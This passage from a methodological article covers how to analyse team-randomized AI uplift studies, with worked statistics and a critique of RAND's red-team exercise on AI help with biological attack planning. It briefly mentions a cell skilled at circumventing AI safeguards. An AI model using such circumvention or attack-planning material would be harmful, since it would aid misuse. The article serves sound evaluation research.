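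The researchers suspected that meetings hadn't changed because one person can't reorganise a meeting alone. They used records of emails, chats, meetings and shared documents to identify each worker's closest coworkers, seven on average. They then split the sample at the median share of these coworkers who had Copilot, 11.9%. If coordination was the obstacle, access to Copilot should have had a larger effect on workers with more colleagues who also had it.

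The effects of access did not differ significantly between the two halves. Access saved 1.4 hours of email a week in the half with more Copilot-using coworkers and 1.2 hours in the other. The largest hint of a team effect came from documents with several authors, which workers with access finished 54 hours sooner in the first half and 18 hours sooner in the second. A rough 95% confidence interval for that 36-hour difference, treating the halves as independent, runs from −23 to 96 hours, so having more colleagues with Copilot could have made no difference or helped a great deal.

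This is weak evidence about teams in which everyone has AI, mainly because the study contained so few of them. Each firm could buy only 300 licences. Even in the half of workers with more access, an average of 37% of close coworkers had Copilot, and the typical worker had two close coworkers with a licence. Workers with a licence also used Copilot in only 41% of weeks on average. If their licensed coworkers did the same, only about 15% of a worker's close coworkers in the high-access half were using it in a given week. Dillon and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been unable to detect team-level effects.

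The experiment randomized each participant's own access to Copilot, but not how many of their colleagues had it. The estimate within each half is therefore sound, but the halves may differ in other ways. For example, firms that concentrated their licences in one department may have chosen one with unusual work.

Another limitation would remain even with higher saturations. Within each half, the researchers compared workers with and without Copilot, which gives something close to a direct effect. If Copilot-using colleagues saved everybody an hour of meetings a week, both groups would gain that hour and the difference between them would stay the same. Detecting such a benefit requires comparing people *without* Copilot across teams randomly assigned to different saturations.

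Li and colleagues varied the number of GPT-4 accounts per team, and their experiment provides better evidence about full access than the Copilot study does. But its main outcome was something each team produced together, so the experiment couldn't separate AI's effect on the people who used it from its effect on their teammates.

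## Analysing the results when there are few teams

Analysts have to estimate the uncertainty in a result from how much the randomized units differ from one another, whether those units are teams, laboratories or sessions.

Breaking this rule produces false positives. In the 24-team trial, where the design effect was 1.9, an analysis that treats members as independent understates the standard error by a factor of √1.9, or 1.38. An estimate that appears to be 1.96 standard errors from zero is actually 1.42 standard errors away. If AI has no effect, chance produces an estimate at least that far from zero about 15.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The false-positive rate rises with team size, and with an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.3 it is about 27% for teams of eight and 45% for teams of twenty. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. With teams of four, a test at 0.005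 would give false positives about 4.2% of the time, instead of the intended 0.5%.

*How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* (Billot, Copas and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that randomized 38 hospitals, with over 22,000 patients, to test a method of assessing people with suspected heart problems. The recommended care was given to 77.3% of patients with the method and 75.3% without it. The correct analysis gives a p-value of 0.56, but a simple test that ignores which hospital patients were in gives one below 0.001.

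### Eight teams worked in full

Suppose eight teams of four take part in an invented study, and researchers randomly choose four teams to have AI.

| Arm | Team averages | Average | Variance of team averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42, 50, 47, 53 | 48 | 22 |
| AI | 55, 60, 49, 64 | 57 | 42 |

The estimated effect is 9 points. The simplest sound analysis treats each team's average as one score and compares the arms with a t-test:

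1. Average the two variances: (22 + 42)/2 = 32.
2. Calculate the standard error of the difference: √(32/4 + 32/4) = 4 points.
3. Divide the estimate by the standard error: t = 9/4 = 2.25.
4. Compare this with a t-distribution with 6 degrees of freedom (eight teams minus two arm averages). The p-value is about 0.065.

The 95% confidence interval is 9 ± 2.45 × 4, or −0.8 to 18.8 points, so AI could have had no effect or about twice the estimated effect. A study this small has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 13 points.

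Scores also vary within teams, with a variance of 64 in this example. An analyst who treats the 32 members as independent gets the same estimate of 9 points but makes weak evidence look strong. The standard error is 3.1 points, t is 2.90, the p-value is about 0.007, and the confidence interval shrinks to between 2.7 and 15.3 points.

With eight teams, a test for differences between teams has little power, so a non-significant result doesn't justify ignoring teams. In these data, the test gives a p-value of about 0.1, and an analyst who relied on it would ignore teams and report a p-value of 0.007. But the estimated ρ is 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to about 0.7, so the data are compatible with teammates' outcomes being uncorrelated or strongly correlated.

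### The same data under other methods

Analysts often prefer methods that use individual scores, because these can handle teams of different sizes and adjust for members' characteristics. Many of these methods were designed for large numbers of clusters. For the eight teams, they all estimate an effect of 9 points, but their p-values differ considerably.

| Method | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
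| 32 independent people | 3.1 | 0.007 |
| Mixed model fitted by maximum likelihood, normal distribution | 3.5 | 0.009 |
| Mixed model fitted by restricted maximum likelihood, normal distribution | 4.0 | 0.024 |
| Cluster-robust errors with the usual correction, 7 degrees of freedom | 3.8 | 0.048 |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | – | 0.063 |
| Team averages, t-test | 4.0 | 0.065 |
| Mixed model with Satterthwaite or Kenward-Roger correction | 4.0 | 0.065 |
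| Bias-reduced cluster-robust errors with Satterthwaite correction | 4.0 | 0.065 |
| Randomization test | – | 0.086 |

Choosing the analysis method before anyone sees the scores stops researchers from trying several methods and reporting whichever result they like. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that reanalyses of social and behavioural studies reached the original qualitative conclusion 74% of the time but closely matched the original estimate only 34%.

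**Mixed models** treat each score as the sum of an arm average, a team difference and an individual difference, and estimate how much teams and individuals vary. When there are few teams, ordinary maximum likelihood underestimates the variation between them because it doesn't account for the arm averages being estimated from the same data. Restricted maximum likelihood corrects this, which raises the standard error from 3.5 to 4.0. But comparing the result with a normal distribution still assumes that the standard error is known exactly, although it is estimated from only eight teams.

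The Satterthwaite correction replaces the normal distribution with a t-distribution. Its degrees of freedom are 2V²/Var(V), where V is the estimated variance of the effect and Var(V) measures how imprecise that estimate is. The eight teams give 6 degrees of freedom. The Kenward-Roger correction can also increase the standard error, though it makes no difference when teams are equal in size, as here. A likelihood ratio test, which compares how well models with and without an AI effect fit the data, gives a p-value of 0.027 for the eight teams. This test doesn't remove the need for a correction. Nugent and Kleinman (2021), in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, warn that it can also have the wrong false-positive rate in small samples.

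By chance, a mixed model can also estimate the variance between teams as zero. If the true ρ is 0.2, this happens in about a fifth of studies with eight teams of four. Some software then sets the degrees of freedom close to the number of people, which repeats the mistake of treating teammates as independent. Analysts can avoid this by fixing the degrees of freedom in advance at the number of teams minus the number of team-level quantities in the model.

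**Cluster-robust standard errors** don't require a model of how teammates' scores are related. Analysts calculate how far each member's score is from the arm average, add up these residuals within each team, and use the squared team totals to estimate the uncertainty. With few teams, the residuals are too small because each arm average is fitted to the same teams. With four teams per arm, the uncorrected variance estimate is 12 instead of 16, a quarter too small. The usual software correction raises it to only about 14.

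In 2002, Bell and McCaffrey proposed a better correction called bias-reduced linearization. It enlarges the residuals just enough to make the variance estimate correct on average under an assumed model of the errors. Pustejovsky and Tipton (2016), in *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing*, extended the method to more complicated regressions and report that it works well in small samples even when the assumed model is wrong. For the eight teams, it gives the correct variance of 16, which is a standard error of 4. A jackknife correction, which leaves out one team at a time, tends to overcorrect and would give a standard error of about 4.6.

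The number of teams in the smaller arm matters most. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (Pesaran and Xie, 2026) shows that the relative bias of the usual estimators depends on that number. In its simulations with two treated clusters, adding untreated clusters made little difference. The paper's own correction generally performed about as well as the best existing methods, but it could produce a negative variance when only two or four clusters were treated. A study with two AI teams and 22 comparison teams is therefore much weaker than one with 12 of each, whichever standard error is used.

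**The wild cluster bootstrap** builds artificial datasets in which AI has no effect. For the eight teams, analysts first subtract the overall average of 52.5 from each score. They then toss a coin for each team and reverse the sign of all its members' differences if the coin lands tails. They calculate a new t-statistic from the resulting scores, and repeat the process many times to see how often chance produces a t at least as large as the real one. Eight teams have only 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs, and 16 of them give a t of at least 2.25 in either direction, so the p-value is 16/256, or 0.063.

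Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007) found in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* that such methods could reduce a false-positive rate of 10% to the intended 5%. Their examples included some with as few as five clusters. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for practitioners, the version that assumes no effect when building the datasets is often much more reliable than standard tests. Research reviewed by Pesaran and Xie found that, with 12 or fewer clusters, replacing the coin toss with a draw from six possible multipliers can improve it further.

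The bootstrap can still fail when very few teams have AI. *Randomization Inference* (2024) adds that the bootstrap seems to be valid with few clusters only if the explanatory variables are distributed in much the same way in every cluster. This condition is hard to meet in a team experiment because AI access is itself an explanatory variable and has the same value for everyone on a team. The bootstrap is a useful check on the t-test of team averages, but it doesn't justify running a study with three AI teams.

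### How many teams each method needs

In *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016) simulated trials in which the treatment had no effect. One set of trials had five people per cluster and a ρ of 0.15, which is fairly close to a team experiment. They generated 50,000 datasets for each number of clusters and counted how often each method gave a significant result at the 5% level.

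| Method | False positives with 6 clusters | With 70 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed model, no correction | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| Generalised estimating equations, no correction | 18.5% | 6.0% |
| Cluster averages | Below 5.2% | Below 5.2% |
| Mixed model, Satterthwaite correction | Below 5.2% | Below 5.2% |
| Generalised estimating equations, Fay-Graubard correction | Below 5.2% | Below 5.2% |

Generalised estimating equations are a regression method that uses cluster-robust standard errors. Without a small-sample correction, the usual advice is at least 30 to 40 clusters for a mixed model and 40 to 50 for estimating equations. *Covariate adjustment in cluster randomised trials*, a practical guide, likewise recommends corrections below about 40 clusters. In the simulations, small errors remained even at 70 clusters. Applying a correction takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to leave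 it out of any team experiment.

Even methods that perform well in simulations can disagree in a single small trial, and the choice between them can change the published conclusion. Kahan and colleagues reanalysed a trial of two blood transfusion policies with 936 patients in six clusters. Every method gave the same estimate, that the more restrictive policy saved 0.7 units of blood per patient, but the p-values differed. Ignoring clusters gave a p-value below 0.001, and analysing cluster averages gave 0.12. The mixed model gave 0.01 without a small-sample correction and 0.04 with one, while estimating equations gave 0.01 without a correction and 0.15 with one.

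Of 99 cluster trials from 2011 that reported how many clusters they had, 64 were at risk of too many false positives. Fourteen of these did not report accounting for clustering, and the other 50 had fewer than 40 clusters but did not report correcting for the small number. Some may have made the correction without mentioning it.

For an uplift study with few, equal-sized teams, a t-test on team averages is a good main analysis. It is easy to check, and more complicated methods give the same answer when properly corrected. A corrected mixed model has an advantage when teams differ greatly in size. Billot and colleagues describe a two-step way to adjust team averages for members' characteristics. Analysts first predict individual scores from those characteristics without using the AI assignment, then compare the teams' average prediction errors.

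Adjusting for a team-level characteristic reduces the degrees of freedom, as pairing does. With eight teams, one such adjustment has to remove about 9% of the variance to keep the confidence interval from widening.

### Randomization tests

A randomization test uses the study's random assignment instead of a theoretical distribution. It assumes that AI made no difference to any score, so the eight teams would have scored the same whichever four were given AI. There are 70 ways to choose those four teams. Analysts recalculate the difference between the arms for each possible choice and count how many of these differences are at least as large as the observed one.

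The AI teams' averages add up to 228. Only two other sets of four teams total at least that much. Replacing the team that scored 49 with the one that scored 50 gives 229, and replacing it with the one that scored 53 gives 232. Swapping the arms in the actual draw and in these two reverses the sign of the difference but not its size, so six of the 70 possible draws give a difference of at least 9 points in either direction. The p-value is therefore 6/70, or 0.086.

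Analysts can get a confidence interval by subtracting a supposed effect from every AI team's score, repeating the test, and doing this for a range of effects to find those the test doesn't reject. For these data, the interval runs from −4 to 22 points, compared with −0.8 to 18.8 for the t-test. It is wider partly because the p-values move in steps of 2/70, so ensuring at least 95% coverage results in about 97%. This calculation assumes that AI adds the same number of points to every team.

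The randomization test doesn't require team scores to follow a normal distribution, and its false-positive rate is correct with any number of teams. But a very small study can't produce a small p-value, because there are few possible assignments of teams, and two of them always count towards the p-value: the actual assignment and the one that swaps treatment and control.

| Teams per arm | Possible draws | Smallest two-sided p | Smallest p if teams are in matched pairs |
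|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

With three teams per arm, as with the six laboratories, the p-value can never reach 0.05. Reaching the stricter threshold of 0.005 requires six teams per arm or nine matched pairs. The p-value of 0.04 from the six-cluster transfusion trial is below the smallest value in the first row, so it depends on the mixed model's assumptions about how clusters vary.

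The test must follow the same randomization procedure that the researchers used. If they matched the teams in pairs, analysts may swap assignments only within pairs. If they allowed only the eight best-balanced of the 70 possible assignments, analysts may use only those eight, and the smallest possible p-value rises to 2/8, or 0.25. Researchers with fewer than about six teams per arm should therefore be careful about restricting the possible assignments, even though balance is especially attractive in a small study.

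### When few people or teams succeed

The difference between counting people and counting teams is even larger when the outcome is pass or fail. Suppose 12 teams of four have AI and 12 don't. All eight members of two AI teams pass, and nobody else does. An exact test that treats the 96 people as independent gives a p-value of 0.006. But teammates may have passed together because they shared a good plan. If AI had no effect and the same two teams would have passed anyway, randomization would put both in the same arm 48% of the time, so the correct p-value is 0.48.

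If each team hands in one product that passes or fails, analysts can use Fisher's exact test, which is a randomization test for counts. With 12 teams per arm and no successes without AI, five of the 12 AI teams would have to succeed for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. Five successes give a p-value of 0.04, and four give 0.09.

If no team in either arm succeeds, that is also only weak evidence that AI is safe. With no successes among 12 AI teams, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from 0 to 26%. Researchers should report that upper limit, because a p-value of 1 could mislead readers into thinking the study showed the arms to be equal.

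When each team member passes or fails separately, analysts often compare the log odds of success, but these are undefined for a team in which everybody fails. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to every team. For a team of four with no successes, this gives odds of 0.5 to 4.5, or a 10% success rate, even if the true chance is 1%. When success is rare, the adjustment pulls the estimated rates in both arms towards 50% and can hide a difference between the arms.

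Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues (2022), in *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome*, simulated trials with 8 to 30 clusters and found that this bias was substantial when clusters averaged ten people and the outcome was rare. It moved the estimate towards no effect by about half of the estimate's standard deviation. Mixed models gave nearly unbiased estimates, but their tests found significant effects too rarely. With eight clusters of about ten people, the false-positive rate was 0.8% instead of 5%, and real effects are also harder to detect with such a strict test.

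Thompson and colleagues think that trials rarely combine few clusters, small clusters and rare outcomes. Team studies of misuse may well combine all three, with teams even smaller than the clusters Thompson and colleagues simulated. Using a randomization test to compare teams' plain success rates avoids the half-success adjustment and handles teams with no successes, but it can't make up for how little information rare successes provide.

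### Teams that drop out

Losing one team can change the result more than any choice of statistical method. If the AI team that averaged 49 had quit before handing in its work, the remaining AI teams would average 59.7, and the estimated effect would rise from 9 points to 11.7. The p-value would fall from 0.065 to 0.021, even though the study would have less data.

Excluding a team that dropped out can be misleading, depending on why it left. If a power cut ended its session, the remaining teams may still be comparable. If its members gave up because the AI's advice hadn't helped them, excluding the team removes a failure from the AI arm. For an outcome such as finishing the task on time, analysts can reasonably count a team that gave up as unsuccessful. Researchers should write that rule down beforehand, with a separate rule for illness and equipment faults.

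Analysts can also try different values for the missing team's score. Using the lowest average of any team in the study, 42, gives an effect of 7.3 points, and using the highest, 64, gives 12.8. The range between these estimates shows roughly how much the result depends on one team, though the missing team's true score could be below 42 or above 64. If more than one or two teams are missing, the range may be too wide to support any conclusion.

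When only some of a team's members are missing, the average of the remaining scores may not represent the team. If weak members leave comparison teams more often than AI teams, the comparison arm will look better than it should. Analysts can fill in missing scores by multiple imputation, which creates several plausible versions of the data. Billot and colleagues point out that the imputation must account for clusters too. Imputation also relies on the recorded data to explain who is missing, so it won't correct for dropout caused by discouragement that nobody measured.

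A team that had AI access but hardly used it should stay in the main analysis rather than be counted as a dropout, and so should participants in the comparison arm who broke the rules. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends also estimating the effect on people who complied, but only as a secondary check.

### Adjusting for help that reached comparison teams

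When a share s of the AI effect reaches the comparison arm, the study measures 1 − s times the true effect. Analysts who don't know s can divide the estimate and its confidence interval by 1 − s for a range of plausible values. For the eight teams, using the t-test's interval:

| Share s reaching comparison teams | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | −0.8 to 18.8 |
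| 0.1 | 10.0 | −0.9 to 20.9 |
| 0.2 | 11.3 | −1.0 to 23.5 |
| 0.3 | 12.9 | −1.1 to 26.8 |
| 0.5 | 18.0 | −1.6 to 37.6 |

The p-value is 0.065 in every row, because the adjustment multiplies the estimate and its standard error by the same amount. Assuming more spillover therefore can't make a nonsignificant result significant. Each interval assumes that s is known. If researchers believe only that s lies between 0 and 0.3, they should report the range that covers all the intervals for those values, from −1.1 to 26.8 points.

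The adjustment assumes that spillover changes the comparison arm's average by s times the true effect, that AI teams gain nothing from other AI teams, and that comparison teams didn't lose points through queues or discouragement. If analysts have evidence of such a loss, they should subtract it from the estimated effect before dividing by 1 − s. Suppose the estimated effect is 9 points, s is 0.2, and waiting for an instrument lowered the comparison teams' average by 2 points. The adjusted effect is (9 − 2)/0.8, or 8.8 points, whereas ignoring the queue would give 11.3.

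Logs and an amnesty survey can help researchers choose a range for s, but neither measures it directly. If one of four comparison teams admits to copying an AI team's plan and the other three had no contact, s could be about 0.25 if the plan gave that team the full benefit of AI access, and lower if it gave less. A developer might prefer a low s and a critic a high one, so researchers should set the range and explain it before they compare the arms' scores.

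Calculating how much spillover it would take to change a decision can be more informative. Suppose a developer would add safeguards whenever the true effect could be as large as 20 points. Without spillover, the upper limit is 18.8, just below that threshold, but it reaches 20 when s is only 0.06.

Dividing by 1 − s doesn't correct the standard error if teams' scores are correlated because they shared help. When one AI team's notes reach three comparison teams, a mistake in those notes can lower all four scores, so the eight teams' results are no longer independent. A randomization test can still check whether AI access affected anyone's score, because if it affected no one, there was no effect to pass on. A small p-value would be evidence of some effect, but it wouldn't show how large the effect would have been without spillover between the arms.

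## Judging a finished study

Readers of a finished uplift study usually see an estimate, a p-value and a few pages of methods. They have to work out from the methods how much independent information the study contained and whether AI help could have spread from the AI arm to the control arm. A 5-point gain may be strong evidence with 60 teams but close to worthless with six.

Medicine has the most developed rules for reporting such details. McCaslin and colleagues refer uplift researchers to the 2025 edition of CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomized clinical trials. CONSORT's 2012 extension for cluster trials adds to the checklist the reason for randomizing clusters, the number of clusters at each stage, and an intraclass correlation for every main outcome.

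### Seven questions for a report

1. What did the researchers randomize? The answer is in the description of the draw, not in the number of participants. If they drew lots for teams, the team is the unit for everything that follows.
2. How many of those units did each arm have, at the start and in the analysis?
3. Who knew whom? A careful report gives the number of acquaintances across arms and explains when the researchers asked.
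4. What did the arms share? This includes rooms, instruments, accounts and helpers, and also the judges who scored the work.
5. How alike were teammates? If members have separate scores, the report should give the intraclass correlation of those scores and its uncertainty, not just the agreement between judges.
6. Did the analysis use the unit from the first question? With 24 teams in two arms, the degrees of freedom should be about 22, however many people took part.
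7. How far does the confidence interval reach? For a safety decision the upper end matters most, and readers should recalculate it for a plausible amount of spillover.

Analyzing a study with the wrong unit can overstate or understate its precision. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that when researchers randomize members within teams, treating the members as independent overstates precision. But in the split-team version of the 24-team trial, ignoring teams would understate precision, giving a standard error of 4.1 points instead of 3.4. Spillover between teammates is usually the bigger concern in that design.

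The guidelines also recommend testing a study's conclusion by restating it in one sentence that names the people and task, what the researchers assigned, the estimated change with its interval, the comparison condition and the period. A claim that can't be restated this way probably goes beyond the evidence.

### The RAND exercise

An early misuse study shows how useful these questions are. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, January 2024) tested two AI models from the summer of 2023. Models have improved so much since then that the result is now mostly of historical interest, but the study is one of the few public misuse studies that randomized whole teams.

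Each team, or "cell", had three researchers who played members of a hostile group and planned a biological attack. Each researcher could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. For each of four scenarios, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and model A, and one had the internet and model B, so four cells worked without AI and eight worked with it.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored alone, then met for two days to discuss their differences before giving final scores. A plan's viability was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores (the square root of their product). An attack needs both parts to work, so a plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while a plan with two 3s gets 3.

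| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight AI cells averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points below the internet-only cells (p = 0.64). No plan scored close to 7, the lowest satisfactory score.

The exercise does well on several of the seven questions. Mouton and colleagues randomized cells, reported how many there were, and compared the cells' scores with a t-test that treated each cell as one unit. They also published every cell's score, so anyone can check the calculation.

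The study is weaker on whether participants knew each other and could share information across cells. Of the 45 participants, including nine in three extra cells, 27 came from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, which helped design and run the exercise. Colleagues had seven weeks to talk, and Mouton and colleagues don't describe any rule against contact between cells or any check for it. Four of the eight judges also came from these two organisations, and Mouton and colleagues don't say whether the judges knew which cells had AI.

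Nor does it give a confidence interval, but the published scores are enough to calculate one:

1. The variance of the scores is 0.34 among the internet-only cells and 0.99 among the AI cells.
2. The standard error of the difference is √(0.34/4 + 0.99/8), or 0.46 points.
3. Dividing −0.22 by 0.46 gives a t of −0.49, the value that Mouton and colleagues report.
4. With about 9.5 degrees of freedom, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.25 to 0.80 points.

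Comparing cells only with others in the same scenario gives a similar interval, from −1.3 to 0.9.

The result is roughly that, among three-person groups of researchers working over seven weeks, access to one of two 2023 models changed the viability of a written plan by −0.22 points (−1.25 to 0.80) compared with the internet alone. This is much narrower than the report's headline finding that planning such an attack was beyond what these models could assist with.

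### What twelve cells could detect

With four cells in one arm and eight in the other, the standard error is √(1/4 + 1/8), or 0.61 standard deviations of cell scores. Multiplying by 3.11, the figure for 80% power with 10 degrees of freedom, gives a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of 1.9 standard deviations. Cell scores had a standard deviation of about 0.89 points within arms, so the MDE was about 1.7 points. A gain of that size would have raised the average plan's score from 3.5 to 5.2, higher than the score of any plan in the table.

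Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, but this is close to the smallest observed difference that would have been significant. If the true effect were 1.0 point, the study would have found a significant result only about 40–50% of the time, depending on whether one assumes equal variance in both arms.

They also estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take a sample ten times as large. By the same calculation, that sample of 120 cells would have only a 25–35% chance of detecting it, and an 80% chance would take 30 to 50 times as many cells as they had. The mistake makes the original exercise look more sensitive than it was, although nobody would run a study that large and a difference of 0.22 points hardly seems worth detecting.

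"No significant difference" could therefore mean that the models were useless for this task, that they improved the average plan by half a point, or even that they made plans worse.

The average could also hide opposite effects on the two parts of a plan. AI cells scored 0.31 points higher on operations and 0.75 points lower on biology, though neither difference was significant. With model A, the operational scores were 0.88 points higher (p = 0.14). The difference might be due to chance, or cells that got little help with the biology may have put more effort into operations. Mouton and colleagues think the second explanation fits one of the cells.

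The chat logs and interviews help narrow the possibilities. Model A refused many detailed questions, and most of its cells went back to ordinary searching. Model B answered more readily but in small pieces, and its users spent time checking its answers. This is decent evidence that the two models, with their safeguards on, gave these cells little help. It is much weaker evidence about models with their safeguards removed, which Mouton and colleagues did not test.

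RAND's researchers give other caveats. The participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, the design may have prevented anybody from producing a viable plan, and the exercise covered planning but not laboratory work. They conclude that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, made two criticisms that seem right. He noted that the same difference in scores could have been significant with many more participants, and he thought that RAND's public summary overstated a result about written plans by referring to the risk of an attack.

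Taken at face value, the interval still rules out an average gain of more than 0.8 points, and so rules out these models having turned typical plans into satisfactory ones. The exercise seems to have excluded a very large average effect but not moderate ones.

### The three extra cells

Besides the 12 main cells, Mouton and colleagues ran three others on the third scenario, all with AI. Two "crimson" cells, which had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all 15 cells. A "black" cell of people skilled at getting around AI safeguards scored 5.24, the highest. Judging by its logs, it seems to have done so mainly by reading the scientific literature carefully, with little help from the model.

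Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether the team had AI. The clearest evidence is that three cells with the same scenario and the same model, B, scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. That four-point range is much larger than the average difference of 0.22 between cells with and without AI.

That comparison is less fair than it looks. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring cells will nearly always be larger than the difference between two averages. The black cell also joined partway through, because other cells were struggling to get useful answers, so it is very unlikely to have been randomly assigned to AI. Only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. If the black cell's score were half a point lower, it would be about 4.7 and no longer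 the highest.

More importantly, no crimson or black cell worked without AI. The crimson cells might have scored 1.0 or 3.0 without it, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell. The three cells' results suggest that teams differ a great deal, which is a reason to recruit more teams and test their members beforehand. The results are not evidence that AI makes little difference to either kind of team.

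### Why small studies mislead in both directions

Having few teams widens the confidence interval, and advice passed from participants with AI to those without it shrinks the estimated effect, so both make a null result more likely. The table gives the chance that a study finds no significant effect when the true effect of AI is to raise scores by 0.8 standard deviations, with teams of four and an intraclass correlation of 0.3.

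| Teams in the study | No spillover | 30% of the effect reaches the comparison arm |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 22% | 52% |
| 12 | 56% | 75% |

With 12 teams and moderate sharing, three out of four such studies would miss a large effect, so readers can learn very little from a null result.

Significant results from small studies can greatly exaggerate the true effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse. An estimate in the RAND exercise had to reach roughly 1 point to be significant. If the true effect had been 0.3 points, any significant estimate would have been at least three times too large, and roughly one in ten significant estimates would have had the wrong sign.

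This exaggeration comes from selection, because significant findings get more attention than other results. If researchers published every result and readers gave them all the same attention, the estimates would be right on average. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites recent evidence that repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. Small samples are only one reason for that, but a reader who sees a large, barely significant uplift from a dozen teams should expect a second study to find a smaller one.

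Readers can account for both problems better with the confidence interval than with "significant" or "not significant". If a developer has decided to add safeguards when AI could raise the viability of a plan by 1 point, the RAND result is reassuring as long as there was no spillover, because the upper end of the interval is 0.80. If a share *s* of the effect reached the internet-only cells, the upper end becomes 0.80/(1 − *s*), which passes 1 point once *s* exceeds 0.2. If the developer's threshold were half a point, the result wouldn't be reassuring even without spillover, because 0.80 is already above it.

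The developer would also want to know the result for its own model. For model A alone, the interval runs from −1.8 to 2.0 points. The upper limit for the two models pooled was reassuringly low partly because model B's cells did badly.

Even a low upper limit on the *average* may miss what matters if the threat model requires only one excellent plan. The best AI cell scored 5.11 and the best internet-only cell 4.32, but the AI arm had eight cells and the internet-only arm had four. Even if AI did nothing, the best of eight would beat the best of four by about 0.35 points on average, and the rest of the gap could easily be chance. The AI cells were also more spread out, which might mean that AI helps some teams and hinders others, but 12 cells are far too few to tell.

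### Description or statistical power?

One response to these difficulties is to describe small studies in detail rather than use them to test hypotheses, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend. They point out that participants vary and that success is hard to measure. They also think regulators and designers don't currently need one unambiguous answer on whether to go ahead.

The Los Alamos pilot is a good test of how useful descriptive results can be, because its day-by-day record shows where people failed. On the first attempt, nine of the ten participants passed the first day, four of those nine passed the second, and everyone who reached the third day passed it. Anyone designing a larger study would know from this record to look closely at the second day, which they could not have learned from a p-value.

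However, the record can't show that AI helped that day. Three of five AI users and one of four comparison participants passed, and an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.5. Even an observer who watched an AI user follow good advice couldn't know whether that person would have failed without the advice.

Variation between participants is also a strange reason to give up on statistics. If people vary a lot, the study needs more participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues partly accept this, since they agree that larger studies are better, other things being equal.

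As a rule of thumb, they suggest making the AI group about as large as one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group would have about 100 participants. This makes some sense, because an attacker who also has a 1% chance of success on each attempt has about a 50% chance of succeeding before quitting, so a success rate of 1% matters.

But 100 participants with that success rate have only a 63% chance of producing at least one success. A 95% chance would require about 300. The rule also covers only the AI group, so it can't show whether the one success was due to AI. And if the threat is a team, the rule requires 100 teams.

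*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* disagrees, but meeting its planning targets would take a huge amount of work in an exercise like RAND's. Detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations of team scores, or about a third of a point, with 80% power at the 0.005 significance threshold would take about 330 cells, or 1,000 people. At 80 hours each, that is 80,000 hours of work.

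A more sensible plan starts from the smallest effect that would change the decision. If that were 1 point, about 28 cells split evenly between two arms would have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 0.05 threshold. That would take 84 people and up to 6,700 hours, which is expensive but affordable for a large developer. The guidelines allow this, because under them researchers should also set a threshold for practical importance in advance and consider tests designed to show that an effect is small.

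The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The guidelines recommend chat logs, screen recordings and interviews to explain *how* AI changed people's work, but they don't accept description as a substitute for an adequate comparison.

Their case is stronger for decisions that depend on a threshold. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state in advance which results would change their assessment of a model. One warning sign in their invented example is an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices. Suppose half of participants succeed without AI and the model provides no uplift. Ruling out a 30-point uplift with 80% power and a 95% confidence interval would take about 44 people per arm working alone, or about 22 teams of four per arm if the intraclass correlation is 0.3. A study of that size is feasible, but one with five people per arm would be too small to rule out the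 uplift reliably.

Description is the better aim when researchers don't yet know which tasks are too hard, where people get stuck, or how they use the system. A descriptive study can guide the design of a larger one.

### What developers disclose

Many results that affect decisions about AI models appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish when they release a model. McCaslin and colleagues found in 2025 that these reports are often written like scientific papers but leave out basic details of method. They give the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 4, which describes the company's controlled trial of AI assistance with planning and acquiring biological weapons. They write that such a trial can be very informative, but less so if outsiders can't examine how it worked. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly reported in 2026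 that uplift studies often leave out details such as the model version, the prompts and the checks on compliance.

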